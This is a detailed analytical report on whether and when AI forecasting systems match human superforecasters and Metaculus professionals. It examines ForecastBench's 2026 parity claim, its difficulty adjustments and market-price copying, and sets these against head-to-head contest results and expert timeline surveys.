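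Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves was also a backtest, mainly of how well each predicted the following six months. The best-performing curve had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, so nobody could have fitted it before the first reasoning models appeared. Its success therefore doesn't mean that forecasters could have predicted the acceleration. The test also can't show whether a curve that levels off would have done better, because all eight were straight or accelerating.

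*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) judges that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in related fields, such as for the growth in transistors per chip, but can't anticipate breakthroughs or plateaus. The AI backtests are too short to add much evidence. Some of the test periods in Pimpale and colleagues' study lasted only two months, and Epoch AI's longest horizon was a year. The October 2025 projection put parity 13 months ahead, and one from mid-2025 put it almost nine years ahead.

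## The ForecastBench parity result of 2026 and what it compares

On ForecastBench, AI systems matched the superforecaster median on dataset questions in May 2026. On 29 June, according to Dominus, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to beat that median on market questions. On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity overall.

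Different systems led on the two question types. The superforecasters still had the best overall score in July. Because that score averages the two types, Cassi's system must have trailed them on dataset questions. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions. The top three came from Torchcast, which has several AI agents analyse each question and combines its own models with commercial ones. An entry joins the preliminary board once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission, so its early ranking depends on the questions with the shortest horizons.

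The latest market scores Dominus gives are from August, when Cassi's system had a Brier Index of 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans.

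### What the test could have missed

The p-values in the July announcement estimate how often a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would, by chance, score at least as far behind them as each entry did. They ranged from 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry to 0.41 for Cassi's. None of the gaps was large enough to rule out equal accuracy, but the test could also have missed a real human lead.

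We can use the market scores to estimate how large a lead the comparison could have missed. Dominus calculates that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220 Brier points (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), compared with 0.0173 for the superforecasters. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore about 0.005. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −0.020 to 0.029, so the superforecasters could still be well ahead.

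Market questions make up half of the overall score, and the uncertainty in them alone gives the overall comparison a standard error of about 0.006. A one-sided test at the 5% level would therefore miss a true deficit of 0.010 about half the time. A deficit of that size equals more than seven months of progress at the rate of 0.016 a year measured in October 2025. The test would probably have detected the 0.017 by which the best AI entries trailed in March, so the July result is good evidence that the gap had shrunk since then, though only weak evidence that it had reached zero.

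### Adjusting for difficulty

The systems in the July announcement had answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024. ForecastBench compares both groups using the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which it calculates differently for the two types of question.

For market questions, the market's own error is the measure of difficulty:

1. Take the market price on the day forecasts were due and calculate its Brier score. This is the question's difficulty.
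2. Subtract it from the forecaster's Brier score on the same question.
3. Average these differences over all the forecaster's questions. A negative average means that the forecaster beat the market.
4. Add the average difficulty of all market questions, which puts the result back on the usual scale.

Suppose a forecaster answers two questions that both resolve no. On the first, the market gives 60% and the forecaster gives 50%, so their scores are 0.36 and 0.25, a difference of −0.11. On the second, the market gives 10% and the forecaster gives 20%, so their scores are 0.01 and 0.04, a difference of 0.03. The average difference is −0.04. Adding this to 0.077, the average difficulty of all market questions in August 2026, would give an adjusted score of 0.037.

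The 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered were harder than average. The superforecasters' raw Brier score on them was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding 0.0769 to that difference gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, or 75.6 on the Brier Index.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model, which assumes that

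Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + random error

The forecaster effect is the same on every question, and the question effect is the same for every forecaster. The model estimates all the effects together. In this invented example, each row shows one forecaster's average score on the questions of each year:

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2025 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
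| Superforecasters | 0.12 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.19 | – |
| Model B | – | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Model C | – | – | 0.11 |

Model A scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions. Model B beat Model A by 0.02 on the 2025 questions, which puts it 0.01 behind the superforecasters. Model C beat Model B by 0.03 on the 2026 questions, which puts it 0.02 ahead of them. Model C's raw score was only 0.01 better than the superforecasters' 2024 score, but the two sets of questions differed in difficulty. Judging by Model A's scores, the 2025 questions were 0.04 harder than the 2024 questions, and judging by Model B's, the 2026 questions were 0.03 easier than the 2025 questions. The 2026 questions were therefore 0.01 harder than the 2024 questions, and adjusting for this raises Model C's lead from 0.01 to 0.02.

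Each link in this chain adds error. If each of the three comparisons has an independent standard error of 0.004, the comparison between Model C and the superforecasters has a standard error of 0.007. In practice, many models connect the rounds, which makes each link more reliable. However, the first caveat the institute lists is the lengthening extrapolation from 2024.

A more worrying error would build up in one direction. The method assumes a model's skill stays constant, but a model's knowledge goes out of date. If Model A did 0.005 worse in 2025 because its training data were old, the method would attribute the drop to harder questions and overstate Model B's performance by 0.005. Model B's own aging could then inflate Model C's result in the same way. The institute limits this by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.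 The prompts also include a recent value of each data series, which should reduce the effect of old training data.

In the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. That supports using the method for a leaderboard, but it is weaker evidence on whether a gap of 0.01 between humans and machines is real, because a ranking can be almost right even when the distances between forecasters are slightly wrong.

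The market adjustment may also be biased, because markets are easier to beat on some questions than on others. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. *TimeSeek* (2026), a separate test of AI forecasters, found the same pattern. A group that faced many uncertain questions could therefore look better than it was. This doesn't seem to have helped the superforecasters, because their lead over the market rose from 0.0173 to 0.0179 when Dominus corrected for their mix of questions.

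### Why an adjusted score can fall below zero

An adjusted Brier score can be negative, unlike a raw one. A forecaster with perfect foresight who answered the superforecasters' 57 market questions would have a raw score of 0. Subtracting the market's 0.1003 and adding the overall average of 0.0769 would give an adjusted score of −0.0234. The Brier Index is undefined for that score because it takes a square root, and a negative number has no real square root.

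The same can happen with dataset questions. In the invented example, a perfect forecaster on the 2026 questions would score −0.01 after its score is adjusted to the difficulty of the 2024 questions.

Forecasters on the leaderboard are still far from this limit. The lowest possible adjusted score depends on which questions a forecaster answered and on the latest average difficulty, so an analyst who fits a levelling-off curve to adjusted scores shouldn't assume that the minimum is zero.

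### A human score from July 2024

Good Judgment objected in July 2026 that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise two years earlier. The institute acknowledges this, and warned in October 2025 that superforecasters might become more accurate, partly by using language models. The July result compares 2026 AI systems with the superforecasters of 2024, so we can't tell how today's superforecasters would do.

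On market questions, the comparison also depends on whether market prices have changed in accuracy since 2024. Beating the market by 0.022 in 2026 is more impressive, relative to the superforecasters' 0.017, than the difference between the two margins suggests if prices have become more accurate, and less impressive if they have become less accurate. The market scored 0.1003 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.0767 on a much larger set that also covers later rounds, but easier later questions could explain the lower score.

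Some recent evidence suggests that superforecasters can still beat markets. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment scored its own forecasts from the day before the election for 16 races. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. A Republican win there would have widened the gap from 0.015 to 0.022. Either gap is close to the 0.0173 from 2024. But a national swing affects many Senate races at once, so 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated questions would. The comparison also included no AI system.

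Metaculus avoids relying on an old human score by having professionals compete against bots each season. Its summer 2026 contest ended in a statistical tie.

Good Judgment also objected that the 2024 panel did little updating, whereas superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as news arrives. As an example, the company cites the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, where its superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the cut happened. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% there improves the Brier score by 0.0064. An advantage of that size on every question would be large relative to the current gap, but this is a single success that the company picked.

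AI entrants don't update their forecasts either. Both sides make one forecast per market question in a round, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It doesn't cover forecasts that clients pay a team to maintain for months. The panel's limited teamwork matters more for fairness, because AI entrants can pool any number of forecasts.

### Luck, familiar questions and scaffolds

With hundreds of entries on the leaderboard, the top score is probably due in part to luck. Suppose ten systems all actually trail the superforecasters by 0.010, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.006. On average, the system with the best score will appear to trail by less than 0.001. Real systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated and this effect is smaller.

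Cassi's record makes luck a less likely explanation for its position. An earlier version of its system was tied for second place in January, and the institute had singled out Cassi before Dominus tested it against the market price. In that test, a system with no real advantage would have had a 0.004 chance of showing one as large as Cassi's. The seventeen entries that were ahead on dataset questions also seem unlikely to be a single lucky result, but if they answered the same questions, the same surprises could have helped them all.

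The dataset questions may favour AI for another reason. Good Judgment argues that data series with clear base rates suit machines, and that AI developers now know the question templates and sources in advance. The superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024 and had to answer many questions in limited time. A developer can build a dedicated tool for forecasting temperatures or share prices, so the score partly measures preparation for this test.

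That kind of preparation is legitimate, because the outcomes are still unknown when the forecasts are due, and it can be useful to anyone who needs forecasts of the same series. But good results on familiar templates are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting one-off political events. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is why it gave so much weight to Cassi's lead on market questions.

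Good Judgment replied that many market questions are similar to dataset questions. Its examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection has some force, but nobody seems to have published separate scores for the market questions that require more political judgement. The institute planned to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026 and add questions that forecasters answer with a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability.

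Alexander agrees that the evidence covers traditional questions and wants to know how quickly AI's success fades on other kinds. These include conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash.

The systems at the top in July also used scaffolds, unlike the plain models at the start of the trend. The institute attributes the progress of Cassi's system since January to incremental improvements, including better handling of evidence and use of data sources.

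Alexander estimates that plain models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. At an improvement rate of 0.016 Brier points a year, that gap is 0.008 points. Suppose plain models improve at that rate for two years, and then a scaffolded system that is better by a further 0.008 takes the record. A line from the first plain model's score to the scaffolded system's score falls by 0.020 a year, a quarter faster than the plain models improved. Extending that line assumes that developers will find another scaffold gain of the same size every two years.

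The use of scaffolds matters less for the announcement itself, since they are a legitimate part of the system if the question is whether any AI system can match the superforecasters. But July is probably several months too early as an estimate of when a plain chatbot will match them.

### Copying the market price

Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The institute records the prices when it creates the questions, ten days before forecasts are due.

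These are scores on market questions from August 2026, with Dominus's figures for the Brier Index converted to adjusted Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of plain models, without the price (median) | 0.235 | 51.5 |
| The same kind of runs, with the price (median) | 0.102 | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price in the prompt | 0.085 | 70.9 |
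| Anyone who submits the price on the due date | 0.077 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.060 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 0.055 | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the typical plain model scores little better than it would by forecasting 50% every time. Including the price improves its score by 0.133, more than five times the gap between the score from copying the price and the superforecasters' score. Even with the price, the models typically score worse than they would by repeating it.

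A forecaster that copies market prices can improve its Brier score by 0.008 by looking up a newer price, which requires no judgement about the event. It still trails the superforecasters by 0.017.

The superforecasters also had the market price, so using it does not give AI an unfair advantage. One superforecaster wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed "about right", and another described moving towards a more confident crowd. On market questions, the comparison therefore mainly measures what each side can add to the price.

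Dominus tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price the entrants saw, but the adjusted scores use the due-date price, which is more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the older price in their prompts.

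Some entries may have beaten the market even though none clearly did. With so many tests, an entry needs a p-value of about 0.0001 to remain significant after correction. If its score is as uncertain as that of Cassi's system, it would have to beat the market by about 0.033, which is more than 40% of the market's average error. Few forecasters with real skill could do that. Cassi's uncorrected result is reasonable evidence that its system adds something, and copying prices alone wouldn't have produced its score.

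What the system adds is less clear. In January, Cassi's software could revise a forecast that differed a lot from the market price, so it used prices in some way. A system might also beat a thinly traded market by finding a better price for the same event elsewhere. Dominus notes that outside teams don't publish their prompts and that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where two good forecasters would often agree anyway.

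*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured more directly how much information a model's forecast adds to the market price. Vaticinus, which also develops forecasting systems, predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then checked how much the predictions improved when it added a model's forecast. It did this for 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026.

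Adding a leading language model's forecast to the price produced an average gain of about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale. If the price typically gave 70% to what happened, that gain would raise it to 70.07%. There was no sign that the gain grew over the two years. For superforecasters, the gain was about 0.09, which would raise 70% to nearly 77%. The superforecaster figure comes from just 23 people and 56 questions in one round, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Outside entries that did their own research seemed to add slightly more than plain models, but Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile.

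Subtracting the market's score doesn't solve the copying problem for rankings, because it changes every forecaster's score by the same amount when they all answer the same questions. Suppose a copier scores 0.080, the same as the market, and an independent forecaster scores 0.090 but typically differs from the market by 20 percentage points. The copier ranks higher, but averaging the independent forecasts with the market price gives a score of 0.075, while averaging the copier's forecasts with it changes nothing. The independent forecaster is therefore more useful to someone who can already see the price.

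In two tests outside ForecastBench, AI systems also scored close to the market. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents that could search the web with betting odds on 104 matches. The odds scored 0.469 and the best agent scored 0.471, on a different scale from ForecastBench's. The agents mostly gave probabilities close to the odds. Gemini's probabilities differed most from the odds, and it also rarely cited the market.

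The other test, by the Financial Times, covered Federal Reserve rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system matched the market, and for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The test used past decisions, with controls to keep the outcomes from the AI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends asking about events that have not happened yet, as ForecastBench and the World Cup test did.

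### What copying does to a trend line

Copying market prices can at first make progress look too fast. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 0.121, 0.103 and 0.085 on market questions, and each improves only by staying closer to the price in its prompt. A straight line through these scores reaches the superforecasters' 0.060 just under 17 months after the third model's release. But the third model already copies the price exactly, so a fourth that uses the same method will also score 0.085 instead of continuing the trend.

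Copying can then make progress look slower than it is. A model that scores 0.090 without copying doesn't set a record, even if it is far better than earlier models at forecasting without help. The record series stays flat until a model scores better than the copied price or copies a newer one. Something like this may have happened in October 2025, when GPT-4.5 still led on market questions although several newer models had taken part.

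Bastani and colleagues therefore preferred the Baseline board, where models aren't given the market price, as a measure of forecasting skill. But neither board's trend on market questions gives a reliable parity date. The Baseline board's improvement of 0.036 a year comes from models that started far behind, and the Tournament board's 0.015 reflects both forecasting skill and copying the market price.

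Removing the price from the prompt also works only while models can't look it up, and Bastani and colleagues warned that more capable models with web access could find prediction markets on their own. An analyst could instead plot how much each new system improves on the latest market price. On that scale, a model that copies the price scores zero however good the market is, and the target is the superforecasters' 0.0173. Almost all the plain models ForecastBench has tested would score below zero, so there would be little upward trend to extend.

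## Direct contests between bots and professional forecasters

Unlike ForecastBench, Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same new questions at the same time. It has published six of these contests, from the third quarter of 2024 to summer 2026.

### How the contests work

The human forecasters are ten professionals, called Pros, whom Metaculus picks for their accuracy on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Outside developers build the competing bots around language models. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which use a standard prompt and minimal scaffolding.

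In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, drawn more or less at random. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus then combines each side into a team, whose forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The human team includes all ten Pros. The bot team is the ten bots with the best total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't qualify by being lucky on the questions that decide the contest. With dozens of bots, one would probably beat the Pros by chance, so Metaculus's *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* (2024) set out a selection method before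 the first contest's questions had all resolved.

### The head-to-head score

The bot team's score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability for it)

A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score that the Pros did better. One question in late 2024 was whether the lowest temperature in Miami that December would be at or above the highest in Anchorage. Metaculus reports that the Pros gave this an 86% chance and the bot gave it 12%. It happened, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.12/0.86) = −196.9.

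The season's result is the average score over all the shared questions. To illustrate an average of about −9, Metaculus imagines a perfect forecaster predicting events that each have a 50% chance of happening. An opponent who randomly says 30% or 70% would score about −9 against the perfect forecaster. If the events each have a 10% chance, an opponent who randomly says 1.9% or 27% would score about the same. The first opponent's errors would add 0.040 to their average Brier score, and the second's would add 0.018. So we can't convert a head-to-head score into a Brier gap without knowing about the questions.

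The two scales differ most for confident forecasts. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% instead of 2% loses 69 more points on the logarithmic scale but only 0.02 more on the Brier scale. The Brier loss on one question cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic loss has no limit. The Miami question alone would lower an average over 96 equally weighted questions by about two points.

Extrapolating a head-to-head score also differs from extrapolating a Brier score because parity is always at zero and both sides' performance can change. If the bots and the Pros improve equally, the score stays the same. Differences in question difficulty mostly cancel out, though a set of very predictable questions leaves little room for a gap between the two. The unpredictability of events also limits the bots' expected lead. Nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so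 that lead can't exceed the Pros' avoidable error, and a trend that passes zero must eventually level off.

### Six seasons of results

The 2024 scores come from Metaculus's *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* and its successor, and the later ones from Metaculus's 2025 and 2026 results posts.

| Season | Bots on the team | Shared questions | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 9 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
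| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 10 | – | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 10 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | – | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is implied by Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result but less precise, with a wider interval. Combining the two seasons gives the Pros a lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a 4-point lead to a 2-point deficit. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 800 questions to establish a lead of 1.25 points, or eight seasons at roughly 100 questions each.

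The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but a worse forecaster can win most questions. Suppose events have a 10% chance, the bots say 10% and the Pros say 5%. The Pros win the nine questions in ten that resolve no, by 5 points each, and lose the tenth by 69, so the bots average about 2 points more per question. Similarly, many of the bots' wins in spring were larger than the Pros'.

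Individual Pros have kept more of a lead. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten beat every bot. Nine did so in spring 2026 and four in summer, when the field had grown to 274 bots. The best of that many bots probably had some luck, so the summer result may slightly overstate the bots' skill.

### A trend line that pointed the wrong way

A straight line fitted to the first four scores shows the bots falling further behind by 3.5 points a quarter. The line reaches zero only when extended backwards, to about December 2023, before the contests began. It predicts a score of −30 for early 2026, but the actual score was −1.25.

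In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus wrote that there was "no clear trend" and that the bots' true score might have been −15 all along. Given the errors in the four scores, the slope's 95% interval runs from −7.8 to 0.8 points a quarter, so the data were compatible with a slight improvement. Even at 0.8 points a quarter, a line through the average of the four scores would not have reached zero until about 2029.

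Publication delays hid the bots' later progress. Metaculus published the results for the second quarter of 2025 that October, and the next comparison with the Pros came out on 2 September 2026, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). Between those dates, the latest published figure in the series was −20. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that the Pros had led every quarter "by a large margin". Good Judgment quoted that phrase in July, when it disputed the parity claim for ForecastBench. By then, the bots had nearly matched the Pros in a contest that closed in April.

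### Why the gap closed

Small samples can explain why the scores seemed to get worse until mid-2025, but not why they then improved from −20.0 to −1.25, a change about four times its standard error. Metaculus ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, but its series has no score against the Pros for that season, so we don't know whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

The questions changed too. The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025. These hurt the bots, as the scores for each type show:

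| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 3.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |

The new types account for about half of the decline between 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. They account for almost none of the later recovery, because the bots improved on all three types. With the 2025 mix of questions, the spring score would still have been about −1.6.

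The spring questions could also have been more predictable, which would have shrunk any gap. Scores on individual questions did vary much less than before, with a standard deviation of about 18 points instead of 42. However, 33% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring bot tournament resolved yes, compared with 20% in the second quarter of 2025, so forecasters could gain less by always leaning towards no. The summer scores again averaged close to zero, although they appear to have varied more. This makes it less likely that the spring result came from unusually easy questions.

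The human team was probably improving as well. The Pros had practised working together, and they told Metaculus that this and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had. Metaculus used its GPT-4o bot as a rough control because the underlying model stayed nearly the same. The bot came 4th of 55 in its first season and 82nd of 96 three seasons later. Ranks depend on who else enters, and the bot's prompt and news source changed slightly, but the fall is large enough to suggest that the other bots were improving even as the bot team's score against the Pros got worse. Head-to-head scores may therefore not show AI progress when the human forecasters are improving too.

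In late 2024, the bots were weakest at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved yes than on those that resolved no. The difference for the bot was 26 percentage points, although both sides were well calibrated. Metaculus thought the Pros generally found better information. On one question, whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, the bot's comments put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion. The bot gave a 3% chance and the Pros gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from its mistake. Such errors usually lose points, and better searching can prevent them.

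Until mid-2025, scaffolds made little difference. One of Metaculus's simple bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, and three of them made the bot team. The best standard one came 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, with none on the team. By 2026 the leading bots did far more research. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several searches at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines several forecasts, according to its developer.

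Newer models helped too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of scaffolds. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots, mostly with the same prompt and different models. The best, using GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points against the others. The one using o3, the best model of mid-2025, averaged 8.5. That difference of about 3 points is well within the margin of error, and much smaller than the 19 points by which the bot team had closed on the Pros. This suggests that scaffolds accounted for much of the bot team's gain. But outside developers could switch models during the season, and nine of the ten best-placed survey respondents used GPT-5.4, which was newer than the models in Metaculus's leading house bots. More reasoning also improved scores in each of eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned.

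### Nine months of model progress

Metaculus estimates in *AI forecasting in 2026* that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, based on the lead of 5 to 11 points that the five best bots had in the fall 2025 tournament. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, which covers 39 developers from that tournament, concludes that scaffolds matter much more once everyone uses leading models.

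That figure may be too high for a typical good scaffold, because the five bots were chosen for scoring well and some of their lead was probably luck. The figure also depends on how fast models improve. If they improved twice as fast, the same lead in points would equal half as many months of progress.

Writing in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Scott Alexander used the estimate to adjust Metaculus's trend line for plain models. He extended the line to July and added nine months of progress, which put the best AI systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the Pros. At the leading models' pace of 0.9 points a month, the systems would close that gap in about six months, around the start of 2027. Subtracting nine months from Metaculus's own projection of June 2027 gives September 2026 instead.

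Alexander warned that the nine-month figure was about nine months old, and several people in the field had told him it was too low. The spring contest results, published two months later, support their view, although the contest compared teams. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, so the near tie was partly due to combining ten bots.

Moving the line by a fixed number of months also assumes that the benefit of scaffolds stays constant. *AI forecasting in 2026* predicts that scaffold improvements will add to model improvements, which would make the line for scaffolded systems steeper. However, Alexander's November estimate of the lead was only six months, and he expected plain models to match top humans by the end of 2026. If the lead is shrinking, plain models are improving faster than the specialised systems.

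### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September. No AI had won the Cup before.

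This result is less informative than the team contests, because luck plays a large part in who comes first on fifty questions. Only two of the ten humans whom Astral Codex Ten counted among the spring leaders were in the top ten again partway through the summer Cup. The ranking also favors entrants who answer many questions. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, but it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

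### What contests and leaderboards can measure

A contest is the better way to find out whether AI has caught up today. Both sides answer the same questions with roughly the same news, so nobody has to estimate whether the 2024 questions were harder than those of 2026. The human forecasters are also up to date, including in their use of AI tools. Bots have a harder time copying human forecasts than on ForecastBench's Tournament board, because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts and tries to avoid questions with close equivalents on prediction markets. Copying is still possible, since 7 of the 19 developers Metaculus surveyed in mid-2025 had their bots look for similar questions or markets.

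Making the contests fair in this way keeps the sample small, because ten Pros can answer only about a hundred questions a season. The questions also have to resolve within months, so as Good Judgment points out, the contests can't show who is better at long-range forecasting. And because the teams and questions change each season, the six scores are a poor basis for a trend line.

Leaderboards are better than contests for measuring the rate of progress because they can test dozens of models in the same way and add new ones continuously. Metaculus runs one alongside its seasonal contests and describes it as a more continuous comparison. It fixes GPT-4o's skill at zero, so a model's score doesn't fall just because the Pros improve.

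An analyst could therefore take the gap from a contest and the slope from a leaderboard. The bots trailed by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, and leading models were improving by 0.9 points a month. If the two scales are comparable, the gap would close in 22 months, around March 2027. The margin of error on the gap alone moves that date by almost ten months in either direction. This projection is far more sensible than the line through four contest scores, which never reaches parity, but its date is still about a year later than the near tie of spring 2026. The slope of 0.9 came from plain models, while the bots in the contest were also gaining from better scaffolds.

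## Expert surveys, and how the projected dates fared

Other predictions of when AI would match top forecasters came from people's judgment instead of a fitted line. Most gave later dates than the trend lines of the time, some by many years.

### Silver against Cowen

On a podcast in 2025, Nate Silver predicted 10–15 years and Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Bastani and colleagues compared these predictions with the trend line in October 2025. Counting from that month, Cowen's range is October 2026 to October 2027 and Silver's is 2035 to 2040.

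On ForecastBench, Silver's dates would have required progress to slow to roughly a tenth of the measured rate. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020, so closing the gap in 10–15 years means improving by 0.0013 to 0.0020 a year. An exponential curve that levels off gives such a late date only if its floor falls within a narrow range. The curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.081 as late as October 2035 only if its floor is less than 0.0002 below that score. A lower floor gives an earlier date, and if the floor is at or above 0.081, the curve never reaches that score.

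However, Silver and Cowen were discussing forecasting in general, and ForecastBench used only yes-or-no questions. Bastani and colleagues thought superforecasters might keep their lead on more complex questions. Parity on the benchmark in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against Silver's timeline, but it doesn't settle the wider disagreement.

### The panel survey

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys people about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry. The panel also started with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights the group's answers to match the US population.

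In the fifth round, which the institute published on 23 February 2026, panellists predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench. Respondents' comments suggest the target was the superforecaster median after the difficulty adjustment, and that a single successful entry would be enough to meet it. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. On the panel's date questions, a median of 2028 normally means the middle respondent gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then.

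All three groups expected much slower progress than the institute's trend line, which at the time projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. The best AI entries were 0.017 behind. Closing that gap by the middle of 2028 would require an improvement of about 0.007 a year, compared with about 0.004 for 2030 and 0.002 for 2033. The trend was about 0.016 a year.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes some of the respondents' reasons. Those who expected an early AI win often pointed to the benchmark's design. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to information helps more than judgment. The human score is fixed, while developers keep entering new systems, so "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Other respondents thought AI would struggle with geopolitical questions,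 where data are sparse and context matters. One superforecaster expected closing the last part of the gap to be "brutally hard", because it takes excellent calibration, knowing when not to be confident, and reliability across unusual types of question.

Good Judgment objected to the institute's description of superforecasters as the "most bullish" group, arguing that many who gave early dates thought beating the benchmark would mean little. The company sells superforecasters' work and chose which comments to quote, so the quotations don't show how common each view was. But the institute's full report also says that respondents disagreed about what reaching the milestone would mean. If many of them considered the benchmark easy to beat, they would presumably have given later dates for AI matching superforecasters in general.

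The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark. Superforecasters also gave the earliest median date here, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Even the group with the earliest projected dates can underestimate progress. The panel's median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, compared with an actual 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI reached three hours in April. Todd, who is on the panel, compared many predictions with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters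 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the panel's fourth round, had already noted that the median expert was underestimating progress on benchmarks.

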